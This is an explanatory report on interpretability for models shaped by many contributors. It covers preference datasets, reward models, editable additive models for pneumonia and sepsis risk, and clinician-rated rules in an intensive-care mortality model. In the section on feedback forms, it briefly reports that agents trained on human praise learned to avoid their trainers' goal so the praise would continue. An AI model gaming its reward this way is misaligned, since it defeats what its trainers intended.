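# Explaining models trained on feedback from many people

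## How feedback from many people enters a model, and what it means to explain the result

Human feedback shapes the behaviour of many machine-learning models. Hospital doctors correct a risk score, volunteers rate notes on social media posts, and chatbot users press a thumbs-up button. Developers then use this feedback to change the models. In this report, a *contributor* is anyone, expert or not, whose feedback trains or changes a model.

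Contributors often know little about what happened to their feedback or why the model now behaves as it does. Two research fields are relevant: interactive machine learning, which studies how people steer a model while it learns, and explainable AI, which studies how to make a model's outputs understandable. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two fields developed separately and how researchers have since begun to combine them. Much of the work concerns one person and one model. *Power to the People*, a survey of interactive systems by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, lists how a crowd might steer a model together as an open problem.

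### The forms feedback takes

A label is the simplest form of feedback. In an example from Teso and colleagues, a user tells a mail sorter that a colleague's message about baseball is personal rather than work-related. The label gives the right answer for one item but no reason for it. In active learning, the system requests labels for the items whose predictions are least certain. This reduces the number of labels needed, but people tire of the requests. Amershi and colleagues recount an experiment in which a robot's constant questions led some of the people teaching it to "lose track of what they were teaching".

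A rating grades an output, as when a viewer gives a film four stars. When people use ratings as rewards to train a software agent, they give more praise than criticism. Amershi and colleagues report that many agents learned to avoid the goal their trainers had in mind, because reaching it ended the task and stopped the praise.

Contributors can also choose between two options, such as two replies to the same question. A collection of these choices is a *preference dataset*. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical record holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Pairwise choice is the dominant form of feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to tune chatbots to people's judgements. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on feedback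 to learning agents and describes pairwise choice as a very limited way for people to express themselves.

Other forms of feedback address how the model reaches its decisions. A system may show the pixels or words that most influenced its decision, and a contributor can then correct that explanation by marking the ones it should have ignored, such as a watermark that happens to appear on one class of images. A contributor can also edit the model directly, for example by lowering the weight of a word in the mail sorter.

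People seem to want these richer forms. In one experiment that Amershi and colleagues describe, researchers showed participants paper mock-ups of an email classifier and let them correct its mistakes however they liked. They gave about 500 pieces of feedback, many of which suggested new features or different weights for existing ones. Labels are still the most common form because they are simple to collect.

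### Where feedback acts

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, sort feedback by the part of the training procedure that it changes. A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the formula below writes as θ. Training looks for the values that give the smallest total error on a set of examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(x, y; \theta)$$

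Feedback can change the dataset D, the loss L or the set Θ of parameter values that the developer allows. Each example in D pairs an input x with a correct answer y, and L grows as the model's output for x moves away from y.

In one example, a public official reviews a model that scores project proposals and asks that the chance of funding rise with the population a project would serve. The developer can add or remove training examples until the data show that pattern, add a penalty to the loss for every violation, or search only among models that obey the rule.

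All three are fair readings of her request, but if she later asks whether she got what she wanted, the answer depends on which one the developer chose. If the developer restricted Θ, the model follows her rule in every case, by construction. With a penalty, the model may still break the rule where doing so improves accuracy elsewhere by enough to outweigh the penalty. Extra examples don't guarantee anything, so somebody has to test the finished model to find out whether it follows the rule.

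Chen and colleagues also separate feedback on particular cases from feedback on the subject as a whole. A radiologist who annotates individual X-rays gives "observation-level" feedback, while a remark about which region of the scan matters is "domain-level". Someone must translate domain-level feedback into mathematics. Suppose a lawyer reviewing a model that predicts reoffending says that one factor usually matters little. The developer might generate data in which the factor no longer correlates with the outcome, or might penalise the model's sensitivity to it. The lawyer will probably never learn which method the developer chose. If the model is simple enough, an expert can skip the translation and change the parameters by hand, in which case Θ contains only the model the expert made.

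When several people contribute feedback, someone must also choose an *aggregation* rule, which combines their feedback into one training signal or one decision. Majority voting and averaging are two examples. Chen and colleagues call every such rule "value-laden" because it may favour one expert over others, and even the way it breaks ties can leave some people under-represented.

Developers can also aggregate without noticing, because the sum in the formula above is itself an aggregation rule. If a developer puts everybody's labels into D and changes nothing else, a contributor with 1,000 labels has 100 times the weight of a contributor with 10.

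### From choices to scores

Choices between two options need an extra step, because a choice gives a winner and no score. The usual bridge is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option i a score r_i, and it makes the chance that a person picks i over j a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two chatbot replies have scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the higher-scoring reply will win about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 12 and 11 would again give 0.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, points out that only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself.

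To obtain the scores, developers train a *reward model* on a preference dataset. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added part that outputs one number per response. For each record, it scores both responses, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the contributor's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the contributor picked the higher-scoring reply and 1.31 if they picked the other. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train a chatbot.

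A gap of 1 between two replies' scores is equally consistent with a crowd in which each person picks the first reply 73% of the time and a crowd in which 73 out of 100 people always pick it and the other 27 never do.

### What counts as an explanation

An *interpretable model* is one whose own calculation a person can read and follow, such as a short rule list or a sum of curves that each depend on one variable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice with three rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes. A *black-box model* has a calculation too large or entangled for a person to follow. Deep neural networks are generally black-box models. Rudin also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret, but secrecy is a different obstacle, since a secret model may be simple.

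For a black box, people usually have to rely on a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. The concern is *faithfulness*, or how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Both inputs correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant would then read that the system expects his arrest because he is black, even though the system did not use race in its calculation.

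Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Asking a crowd of contributors whether an explanation makes sense measures its plausibility. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not measure faithfulness either. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and do better at their task, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the system works.

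A better test, which doesn't rely on human opinion, is to delete the words that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg still expect no method to pass everywhere, and they argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. They also warn that researchers should check any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable". For example, some researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers by which a language network weighs its input words, as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

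How well a model predicts is separate from whether anyone can understand how it works. A common measure of prediction for yes-or-no outcomes is the *AUC*, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death for five patients. The two who died had predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and the three who survived had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The model gave the patient who died the higher risk in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

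*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.91 for a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women. It also explains that dividing all the estimated risks by 100 would make every woman look safe without changing the AUC, so no AUC, however high, is enough to show that a model is useful.

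Rudin disputes the common belief in the field that readable models predict less accurately than black boxes. She disputes it most strongly for data made up of meaningful measured features.

### Who is asking

People want explanations to answer different questions. A developer wants to know what the model learned from the data, including unintended patterns. An expert who has to act on the output, such as a doctor reading a risk score, wants to know whether the reasoning is sound. An end user who has clicked a button a few hundred times may only want to know what those clicks changed.

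A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. If the doctor learns that a patient's age raised the score, she can judge whether that makes medical sense, but a contributor learns nothing from it about their own feedback. To find out what that feedback did, a developer has to compare the model with a version that lacks it. This is easy after a direct edit, but it takes a lot of compute when it means training a large network again. One vote among a million may have made no measurable difference.

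Sometimes an answer about the group is enough. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which users who saw the value of their ratings to the whole community rated more films than users who did not. Users who saw the value of their ratings to people with similar tastes rated even more.

Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, tested a decision-support system with clinicians in three countries and found that machine-learning experts could not accurately predict which outputs would give the clinicians most confidence in the model. Confidence is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so the result shows a gap between machine-learning experts and clinicians but does not establish which outputs deserved confidence. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, note that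 interpretability generally means how well one user's understanding of a system matches what the system does. Researchers know much less about workplaces where a whole team has to coordinate around a model.

### Why many contributors might make it harder

There are at least five reasons why a model trained on feedback from many people might be harder to explain than one trained on feedback from one person. These are hypotheses, and a well-documented system could provide evidence against any of them.

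- Aggregation can yield a view that nobody holds. Suppose three clinicians each reject a different one of three rules: a majority vote on each rule keeps all three, and every clinician ends up with a rule set that they would have refused.
- Disagreement goes unrecorded. "Two reasonable annotators may disagree", as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts it, but the usual preference record has no field for who chose or under what instructions, and such *hidden context* (information that affected a judgement but is missing from the training data) is hard to recover later.
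- Nothing links a behaviour to the feedback behind it. Teso and colleagues observe that ordinary active learning gives users no information about the effect of their labels, and once a developer has pooled thousands of people's labels, the developer may be unable to trace the effect either.
- Contributors use different vocabularies. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021) describes a system that estimated, from the feedback of 61 engineering students, which models each student would find interpretable, and the estimates could differ substantially between students.
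- Developers choose flexible models because these can absorb conflicting signals. A short rule list has to take one side where contributors disagree, whereas a large network can fit many of their contradictory judgements by latching on to small differences between cases, and nobody can then read how it did so.

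## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read and edit

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, spanning several institutions, that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature of a patient one fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers still rejected the networks as too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

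Their reason came from a third method, which produced if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But if doctors had used the rule to decide whom to admit, they would have sent asthmatic patients home, where their risk is much higher.

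The researchers assumed that the networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they did not know what other patterns might need removing. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk and nobody would notice. Logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight, but a person could see that weight and change it.

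### A sum of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a *generalized additive model*, or GAM. Where logistic regression has one weight per feature, a GAM has one curve per feature, so risk can stay flat until the age of 50 and climb afterwards. Their version, the GA2M, also has terms that depend on two features at once. If p is the probability of death, the model is:

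$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The left-hand side is the log odds of death. The constant β₀ sets the baseline, each f_j is a curve for one feature, and each f_ij is a heat map for a pair of features. Training fits the curves first, then finds pairs that account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia data had 46 features, and therefore 1,035 possible pairs. The final model kept 10 of those pairs, for 56 graphs in all.

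Take an 86-year-old man with a temperature above 41.5°C, and suppose that all his other terms are zero. The baseline is about −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% risk. His age adds 0.35. A fever that high adds "a full point or more", so take it as 1:

$$-2.197 + 0.35 + 1 = -0.847, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.847}} \approx 0.30$$

A 40-year-old with the same fever scores −0.27 for age, and his risk comes to about 19%. A doctor could do these sums by hand, and they are a fully faithful explanation because they are the model's own calculation.

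If the older man had asthma, the model would add a negative number and his risk would fall below 30%. A doctor can set the asthma graph to zero, which puts him back at 30%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues centre every graph so that its average over the training patients is zero, so removing a graph doesn't push the predictions up or down overall. Dropping asthma from the data and retraining would be less clean, because the graphs for correlated features, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, might change to absorb part of the same pattern.

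The graphs also exposed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where no patient had a recorded rate. Staff had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered zero. The graphs don't show what causes a pattern, however. Predicted risk jumps at 67, for example, and Caruana and colleagues can't say whether this reflects retirement, a change of health insurance or something else.

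### How well the readable model predicted

Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the pneumonia task, with 4,352 test patients, and on a second task, with 100,823. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Two of the methods, random forests and LogitBoost, are black-box methods that combine many decision trees.

| Method | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
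|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M came first on pneumonia and missed first place on readmission by 0.0002. But the pneumonia differences are small. If the test patients died at the same rate as the whole dataset, only about 470 of them died, and gaps of less than 0.01 could easily be due to chance. The table doesn't include a neural network, but elsewhere Caruana and colleagues put the old networks about 0.02 above logistic regression on this dataset, or roughly 0.86. So the GA2M about matched the model that the 1990s researchers had been afraid to use.

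Expert knowledge could also lower accuracy. For the original project, medical experts had divided each continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, such as ages 18–39 and 40–54. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on those ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC was about 0.01 lower.

The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so nobody is likely to read them all. Caruana and colleagues instead list the terms that matter most for one patient at a time, which lets a doctor check a prediction without reading the whole model. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the list starts with 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

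*GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) repeated the 2015 pneumonia comparison with XGBoost, a popular method for boosted trees, and reported AUCs of 0.850 for XGBoost, 0.845 for random forests and 0.853 for a GAM. Neither comparison includes a tabular foundation model, a large network that developers train on many tables in advance so that it can make predictions for a new one. The readable model did not do measurably worse than its rivals in 2015 or 2021, but these results can't establish how it would compare with the best methods of 2026.

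### An editor for the curves

Changing a GAM used to require writing code, so most doctors couldn't do it. GAM Changer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets people edit the model's graphs in a web browser. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuller version and its first uses.

An editor loads a trained model and a sample of patients. The screen shows the graph for the most important feature, and the editor can switch to any other. The model divides a continuous feature such as age into narrow bins with one score each, so the curve is really a row of small steps. The editor drags a box around some of the steps and picks an operation:

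- Move shifts the selected scores up or down.
- Interpolate replaces them with a straight line between the two ends of the selection.
- The monotonicity tool makes the scores only rise, or only fall, while changing them as little as possible. Bins with many patients count for more in the calculation.
- Align gives every selected bin the score of the left end, the right end or the average.
- Delete sets the scores to zero, so that the feature has no effect there.

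A panel next to the graph recalculates the model's accuracy and AUC after each edit, either for the whole sample, for the patients in the selected region, or for a subgroup such as women. The subgroup view matters because an edit that barely changes overall accuracy may still harm a small group.

A second panel describes the patients whom the edit affects. It compares the distribution of every other feature among those patients with its distribution in the training data, and lists the features with the largest differences first. Suppose women make up half of the patients in the training data but 80% of the affected patients. The straight-line distance between the two distributions, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), is about 0.42, and sex will appear near the top of the list.

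The third panel stores a snapshot of the model after each edit, with a timestamp, an identifier and a message in which the editor can give reasons. Editors can return to any earlier snapshot or discard an edit, and they must confirm all of their edits before saving the model.

### What the doctors changed

Two physicians on the research team tried the tool on real models. For the pneumonia model, a machine-learning researcher operated the tool on a video call with one of the physicians and two other researchers. The group deleted the effect of asthma, so the model gave asthmatic patients an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

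The age curve had two faults. The predicted chance of dying rose by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, so the group drew a straight line from 81 to 87. Past 100, the risk fell to that of patients 30 years younger. This may have come from a handful of unusually robust people, and the physicians feared that the low scores would lead very old patients to miss out on care. The group raised these scores to match those of slightly younger patients. This edit affected 28 people in the sample, most of them women, and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 because the model now wrongly predicted death for two survivors.

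The other model predicted which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the physicians had trained it on the records of 26,564 children, and it had an AUC of 0.865. This time the physician made the edits, after discussing them with three researchers. The model gave a child with a temperature of 96°F a higher risk than a child at 95°F, which makes no physiological sense, so the physician smoothed out the peak. The physician also removed small dips in risk at high fevers, worried about a child who dies "because he didn't trigger the model by falling into one of those dips".

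Predicted risk fluctuated as children's breathing rates rose above normal for their age. The physician smoothed out the fluctuations with the monotonicity tool because it kept a plateau at rates common in asthma and bronchiolitis, which rarely call for sepsis treatment. A straight line would have removed both the fluctuations and the plateau.

The physician raised the scores for very low blood pressure even though many of those readings are probably errors, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer sick children. Wang and colleagues note that an editor might make the opposite choice in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. The edited curve therefore reflects a judgment about which mistakes are worse, as well as medical knowledge.

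The accuracy panel can't show whether such edits are right, because in both sessions it ran on 5,000 patients from the training data, who had received the same treatments that produced the misleading patterns. An edit that protects asthmatic patients should, if anything, slightly lower the measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy on existing data as secondary for this reason. They planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time, which would be a much better test.

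### When two editors disagree

Wang and colleagues also gave the tool to seven data scientists, four from finance, two from healthcare and one from media. Each spent about an hour with a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tool 6.14 on average for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment. The researchers had recruited the participants, who already built GAMs, through the message board of a GAM software library. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of how a doctor would fare without help.

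All seven participants had found implausible patterns in their own work, and many had to fix them. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants reasons, and those reasons will seem strange if they come from an implausible curve. The participants usually fixed such patterns indirectly, for example by dropping a feature or by training many versions of a model and keeping one whose curves looked sensible.

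The model's score for repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level until 8%, and then fell, so people with almost no debt scored lower than people with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans, but they responded differently. Two raised the scores at the low end, one because other features already covered inexperience and the other because a model should not "punish people with no debt". A third was uncomfortable with the change and would have asked finance experts first. A fourth kept the trend and only smoothed out its bumps.

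GAM Changer has no procedure for settling a disagreement like this. Colleagues can compare snapshots, read each other's reasons and restore an earlier version, but they can't vote, and the tool can't combine two sets of edits. Wang and colleagues plan to add merging and simultaneous editing. In the two hospital cases, people combined their views by talking on a video call. Elsewhere, the result may depend on who saves the file last or who has authority. At one participant's company, for example, a legal compliance team decided which features the model could use.

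Edits from different doctors should usually be easy to merge, because a GAM adds its terms together. If one doctor edits the temperature curve and another edits the blood pressure curve, both edits can go into the same model. Merging is harder when they edit the same part of the same curve. Software could average the two versions without making the model less readable, but if one doctor wants to keep a dip and the other wants to remove it, the average is a dip half as deep, which neither asked for.

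Unlike pooled labels, the history gives contributors a record of which edit changed which scores and, if the editor wrote it down, why. One participant wanted to use it as a reference when writing documentation for auditors. It is less complete as a record of who thought what. Wang and colleagues describe no field for the editor's name (one participant typed theirs into the message), and an objection rejected on the call goes unrecorded unless somebody notes it. Researchers can avoid this by collecting each expert's judgement separately, as one team did with fifteen intensive-care clinicians.

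### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

The pneumonia results fit Rudin's view that readable models need not predict worse than black boxes. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that very simple models are enough for most tabular data with noisy outcomes. An outcome is noisy if the features don't determine it, as when two patients with identical records fare differently. She calls a model simple if it fits on a sheet of paper, as a GAM or a carefully optimised decision tree can. She thinks earlier statisticians saw a trade-off between readability and accuracy because they compared black boxes with straight-line models and trees from the crude algorithms of the 1980s.

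Her formal argument uses the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the effect its name in 2001. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set by how far a model's loss may exceed that of the best model:

$$R_\epsilon = \{ f \in F : L(f) - L(f^*) \le \epsilon \}$$

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L is the loss, f* is the best model and ε is the tolerance. If the best model has a loss of 0.30 and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model with a loss of 0.31 or less.

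Rudin argues that noise makes a model's measured loss vary more, so complex models do worse on new data and developers have to use simpler model classes. In those classes, a larger fraction of the models perform about equally well, so the Rashomon set is relatively large. Rudin also argues that near a curve with many bends there is usually a smoother curve that gives almost the same predictions, and a large enough Rashomon set includes both. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a 2019 result that, under weak assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model.

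The argument is about whether a simple model exists, and Rudin acknowledged in 2018 that finding it can be a hard computational problem. Her practical evidence includes a credit-scoring competition that FICO ran that year. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and correcting them. The missing heart rates in the pneumonia data are the sort of error that people can find this way.

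Rudin excludes image recognition and language from her argument, because the right answer there is seldom in doubt and large networks do far better than readable models. Preference datasets combine language with noisy human choices, so her argument doesn't show how much accuracy a readable reward model would lose.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that developers can now compute the Rashomon set for some kinds of model and search it for the fairest member. They could also search it for a model that a group of experts accepts. *Can we Agree?* stresses that models in the set can rely on different features. Because these models are about equally accurate, accuracy rarely settles a dispute between editors. The edit for patients over 100, for example, changed accuracy by only 0.0004. Both versions of that model are in the set under any reasonable tolerance,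 so someone has to choose between them on other grounds.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplicity has a drawback that Rudin's comparison can miss. They study a process such as college admissions, with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. An applicant's true merit depends on their features but not on their group. They call a rule simple if it sorts applicants into cells, each defined by fixing some features and ignoring the others, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Short rule lists and small decision trees work this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that whenever such a rule lumps together people of different merit, some more complex rule is both more accurate and fairer to the disadvantaged group.

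Their example is a college that stops reading essays. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of advantaged applicants and 30% of disadvantaged applicants with the same grades write strong essays. Without the essays, all of these applicants get the same score, and a disadvantaged student can no longer stand out by writing an excellent one. The college also now has a reason to consider group membership, which added no information when it read the essays but now helps predict their quality. If it uses group membership, it will rank every disadvantaged applicant below every advantaged applicant with the same grades.

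This result doesn't contradict Rudin's. The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, but the improvement may be tiny, and a developer with limited, noisy data may be unable to find it. The theorem also depends on that one definition of simplicity, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan emphasise. A GAM that keeps all 46 features does not put patients into coarse cells and average them, so the theorem does not cover the pneumonia model directly. It applies much better to the very short rule lists that Rudin also recommends. Anyone who deploys such a list should check which people it treats as identical.

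In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) found a loss of accuracy. Medical records contain many hundreds of detailed codes for drugs and diagnoses, while clinicians think in broader concepts such as anxiety. Their method defines each concept as a list of codes and counts it as present if the patient has any of them. Logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the concepts alone.

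A person starts each list with one code, and the algorithm proposes additions. It finds the 5% of codes that would help prediction most, then proposes the one the person seems most likely to accept, given their earlier answers. For example, someone building the concept "anxiety" would accept a code for generalised anxiety but reject one for insomnia, even if it improved the predictions.

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this on restaurant reviews and on the records of patients with depression, where the task was to predict who would receive a certain kind of antipsychotic drug. Guessing would be right half the time. On the reviews, the concept model was right 78.0% of the time and a random forest 93.5%. On the psychiatric records, the figures were 60.6% and 67.0%. A program simulated the human feedback by accepting every code on a list the researchers had written in advance, whereas real people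 would make mistakes and disagree with one another.

The review result fits Rudin's account, since reviews are language. The psychiatric result is harder for her account to explain, because the data are tabular and the outcome is clearly noisy. But Lage and Doshi-Velez did not try a GAM or an optimised tree on those records, so an equally accurate readable model may exist. The concept model also beat a sparse logistic regression on the raw codes, which was right 58.8% of the time. Part of the concept model's gap to the random forest may therefore come from requiring every concept to match what a person already has in mind. That requirement is stricter than readability, and it would be stricter still if several people had to agree on the concepts.

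## Fifteen clinicians rating the rules of an intensive-care model

Experts can also shape a readable model by rating its rules separately, without meeting to discuss them. In *expert-augmented machine learning*, a formula turns the pooled ratings into a penalty on each rule. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Unlike the doctors who redrew the pneumonia curves, these experts did not edit the model directly.

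### Where the rules come from

The rules come from RuleFit, an algorithm Friedman and Popescu described in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It starts with gradient boosting, which trains many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. A tree splits patients by one measurement at a time, and every path down the tree is a rule. Suppose a tree separates patients over 75 from the rest, then splits the older group by whether systolic blood pressure is below 90. One path gives the rule "over 75, with systolic pressure below 90", which is 1 for patients who meet both conditions and 0 for everyone else.

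The trees produce far more rules than anyone wants to read, about 2,000 in the intensive-care case. RuleFit therefore fits a weighted sum of the rules and charges for every weight:

$$\min_{a}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\Big(y_i,\; a_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\, r_k(x_i)\Big) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} |a_k|$$

Here r_k(x_i) is the value of rule k for patient i, a_k is the rule's weight, and L is again the loss. The last term, the lasso penalty, makes many weights exactly zero, and a larger λ usually leaves fewer rules. Suppose the invented rule has a weight of 0.6. Meeting the rule then multiplies a patient's odds of death by e^0.6, or about 1.8, if nothing else changes.

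*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) explains that this should reduce accuracy only a little, because the linear model starts with all the rules that defined the trees. In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, Fokkema (2017) tested a later implementation on four benchmark datasets and found that it was about as accurate as random forests while using fewer variables.

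Gennatas and colleagues applied RuleFit to data from 24,508 patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. The model used 17 variables, such as age, heart rate and blood test results, and kept 126 rules. Before any expert input, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients who died and on patients who survived) was 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest. Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off for predicting death, so an AUC comparison would have been more informative.

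### From fifteen ratings to a penalty

Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then used a website to rate all 126 rules. For each rule, it showed the typical values and ranges for the patients who met the rule, next to those for all patients. The clinicians rated each rule from 1 (being in this group greatly lowers the risk of death) to 5 (greatly raises it), with 3 meaning no effect. They did not see how many of the patients had died. The task took them 41 minutes on average, whereas reviewing thousands of patient records would have been impractical.

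Suppose that six clinicians give the invented rule a 4 and nine give it a 5. Its average is 4.6, which puts it 115th when the 126 rules are in order from lowest to highest perceived risk. In the data, 18% of the patients who meet the rule died, which puts it only 70th in order of actual death rate. The method compares the two ranks because a rating from 1 to 5 doesn't translate into any particular death rate:

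$$\Delta_k = \text{rank}_k^{\text{data}} - \text{rank}_k^{\text{clinicians}} = 70 - 115 = -45$$

A negative gap means that the clinicians thought the patients were in more danger than the data suggested.

Gennatas and colleagues used the gap in two ways. The "hard" version sorts the rules into five bands by the absolute size of the gap, drops the bands with the largest gaps and refits the model. If each band is ten places wide, the invented rule falls in the band with the largest gaps and is among the first dropped. The "soft" version keeps every rule but raises the penalty on the weights of disputed rules. The invented rule's weight might shrink from 0.6 to 0.2, so a patient who meets the rule would have their odds of death multiplied by about 1.2 instead of 1.8.

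### Who was wrong

The clinicians' ratings mostly agreed with the data. When Gennatas and colleagues divided the rules into five groups by average rating, the death rate rose steadily from the lowest-rated group to the highest. They then examined the twelve rules with the largest gaps between the clinicians' ratings and the data, six in each direction.

Some of these gaps looked like mistakes by the clinicians. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in reasonable condition. They also underestimated the danger of high levels of urea nitrogen or bilirubin in the blood, although earlier research had linked both to death.

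Other gaps exposed faults in the data. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how responsive a patient is, and the least responsive patients score lowest. Staff could not assess patients with a breathing tube, and the database listed those patients with the lowest possible score. The clinicians took low scores as a sign of grave illness, but many of the scores only meant that the patient had a tube. Of the 1,236 patients who scored below 8 and had no tube, 28% died. Of the 6,493 patients with a tube, 19% died. The model had no variable for the tube, so it could not distinguish the two groups directly.

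A measure of how well the lungs supply the blood with oxygen had a different problem. High values are healthy, but two rules linked high values to more deaths than the clinicians expected. The measure was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Both rules had a threshold just above that number, so they excluded every patient with a filled-in value. About 60% of the remaining patients had a breathing tube. Above one of the thresholds, 13% of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without:

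$$0.6 \times 13\% + 0.4 \times 4.6\% \approx 9.6\%$$

This is close to the 10% death rate for one of the disputed rules. The clinicians were right about oxygen, and the rule was mostly identifying patients with breathing tubes.

A standard post-hoc explanation would probably not have revealed this. The oxygen measure was the most important variable both in a random forest that predicted death and in one that predicted the clinicians' ratings. So a chart of important variables would have looked sensible to the clinicians, even though the model used the measure for a different reason.

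But the gap can't show whether the clinicians or the model is wrong. A person has to investigate each disputed rule, as Gennatas and colleagues did. The filter penalises a rule about high urea nitrogen, which the clinicians underrated, just as it penalises a rule that depends on a data fault.

### Accuracy on later patients

Gennatas and colleagues trained their models on 70% of the original records and tested them on three sets of patients. One set was the remaining 30%, where dropping disputed rules lowered the AUC. RuleFit had chosen those rules because they fitted the original data, and these patients' records came from the same data and had the same faults.

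The second test set had the same patients, but the database's curators had since rebuilt it from the raw records and changed many values. The third had new patients from 2008 to 2012. Dropping the most disputed rules raised the AUC on both sets, but it fell again when the researchers kept only the 53 least disputed rules, perhaps because the model had become too simple.

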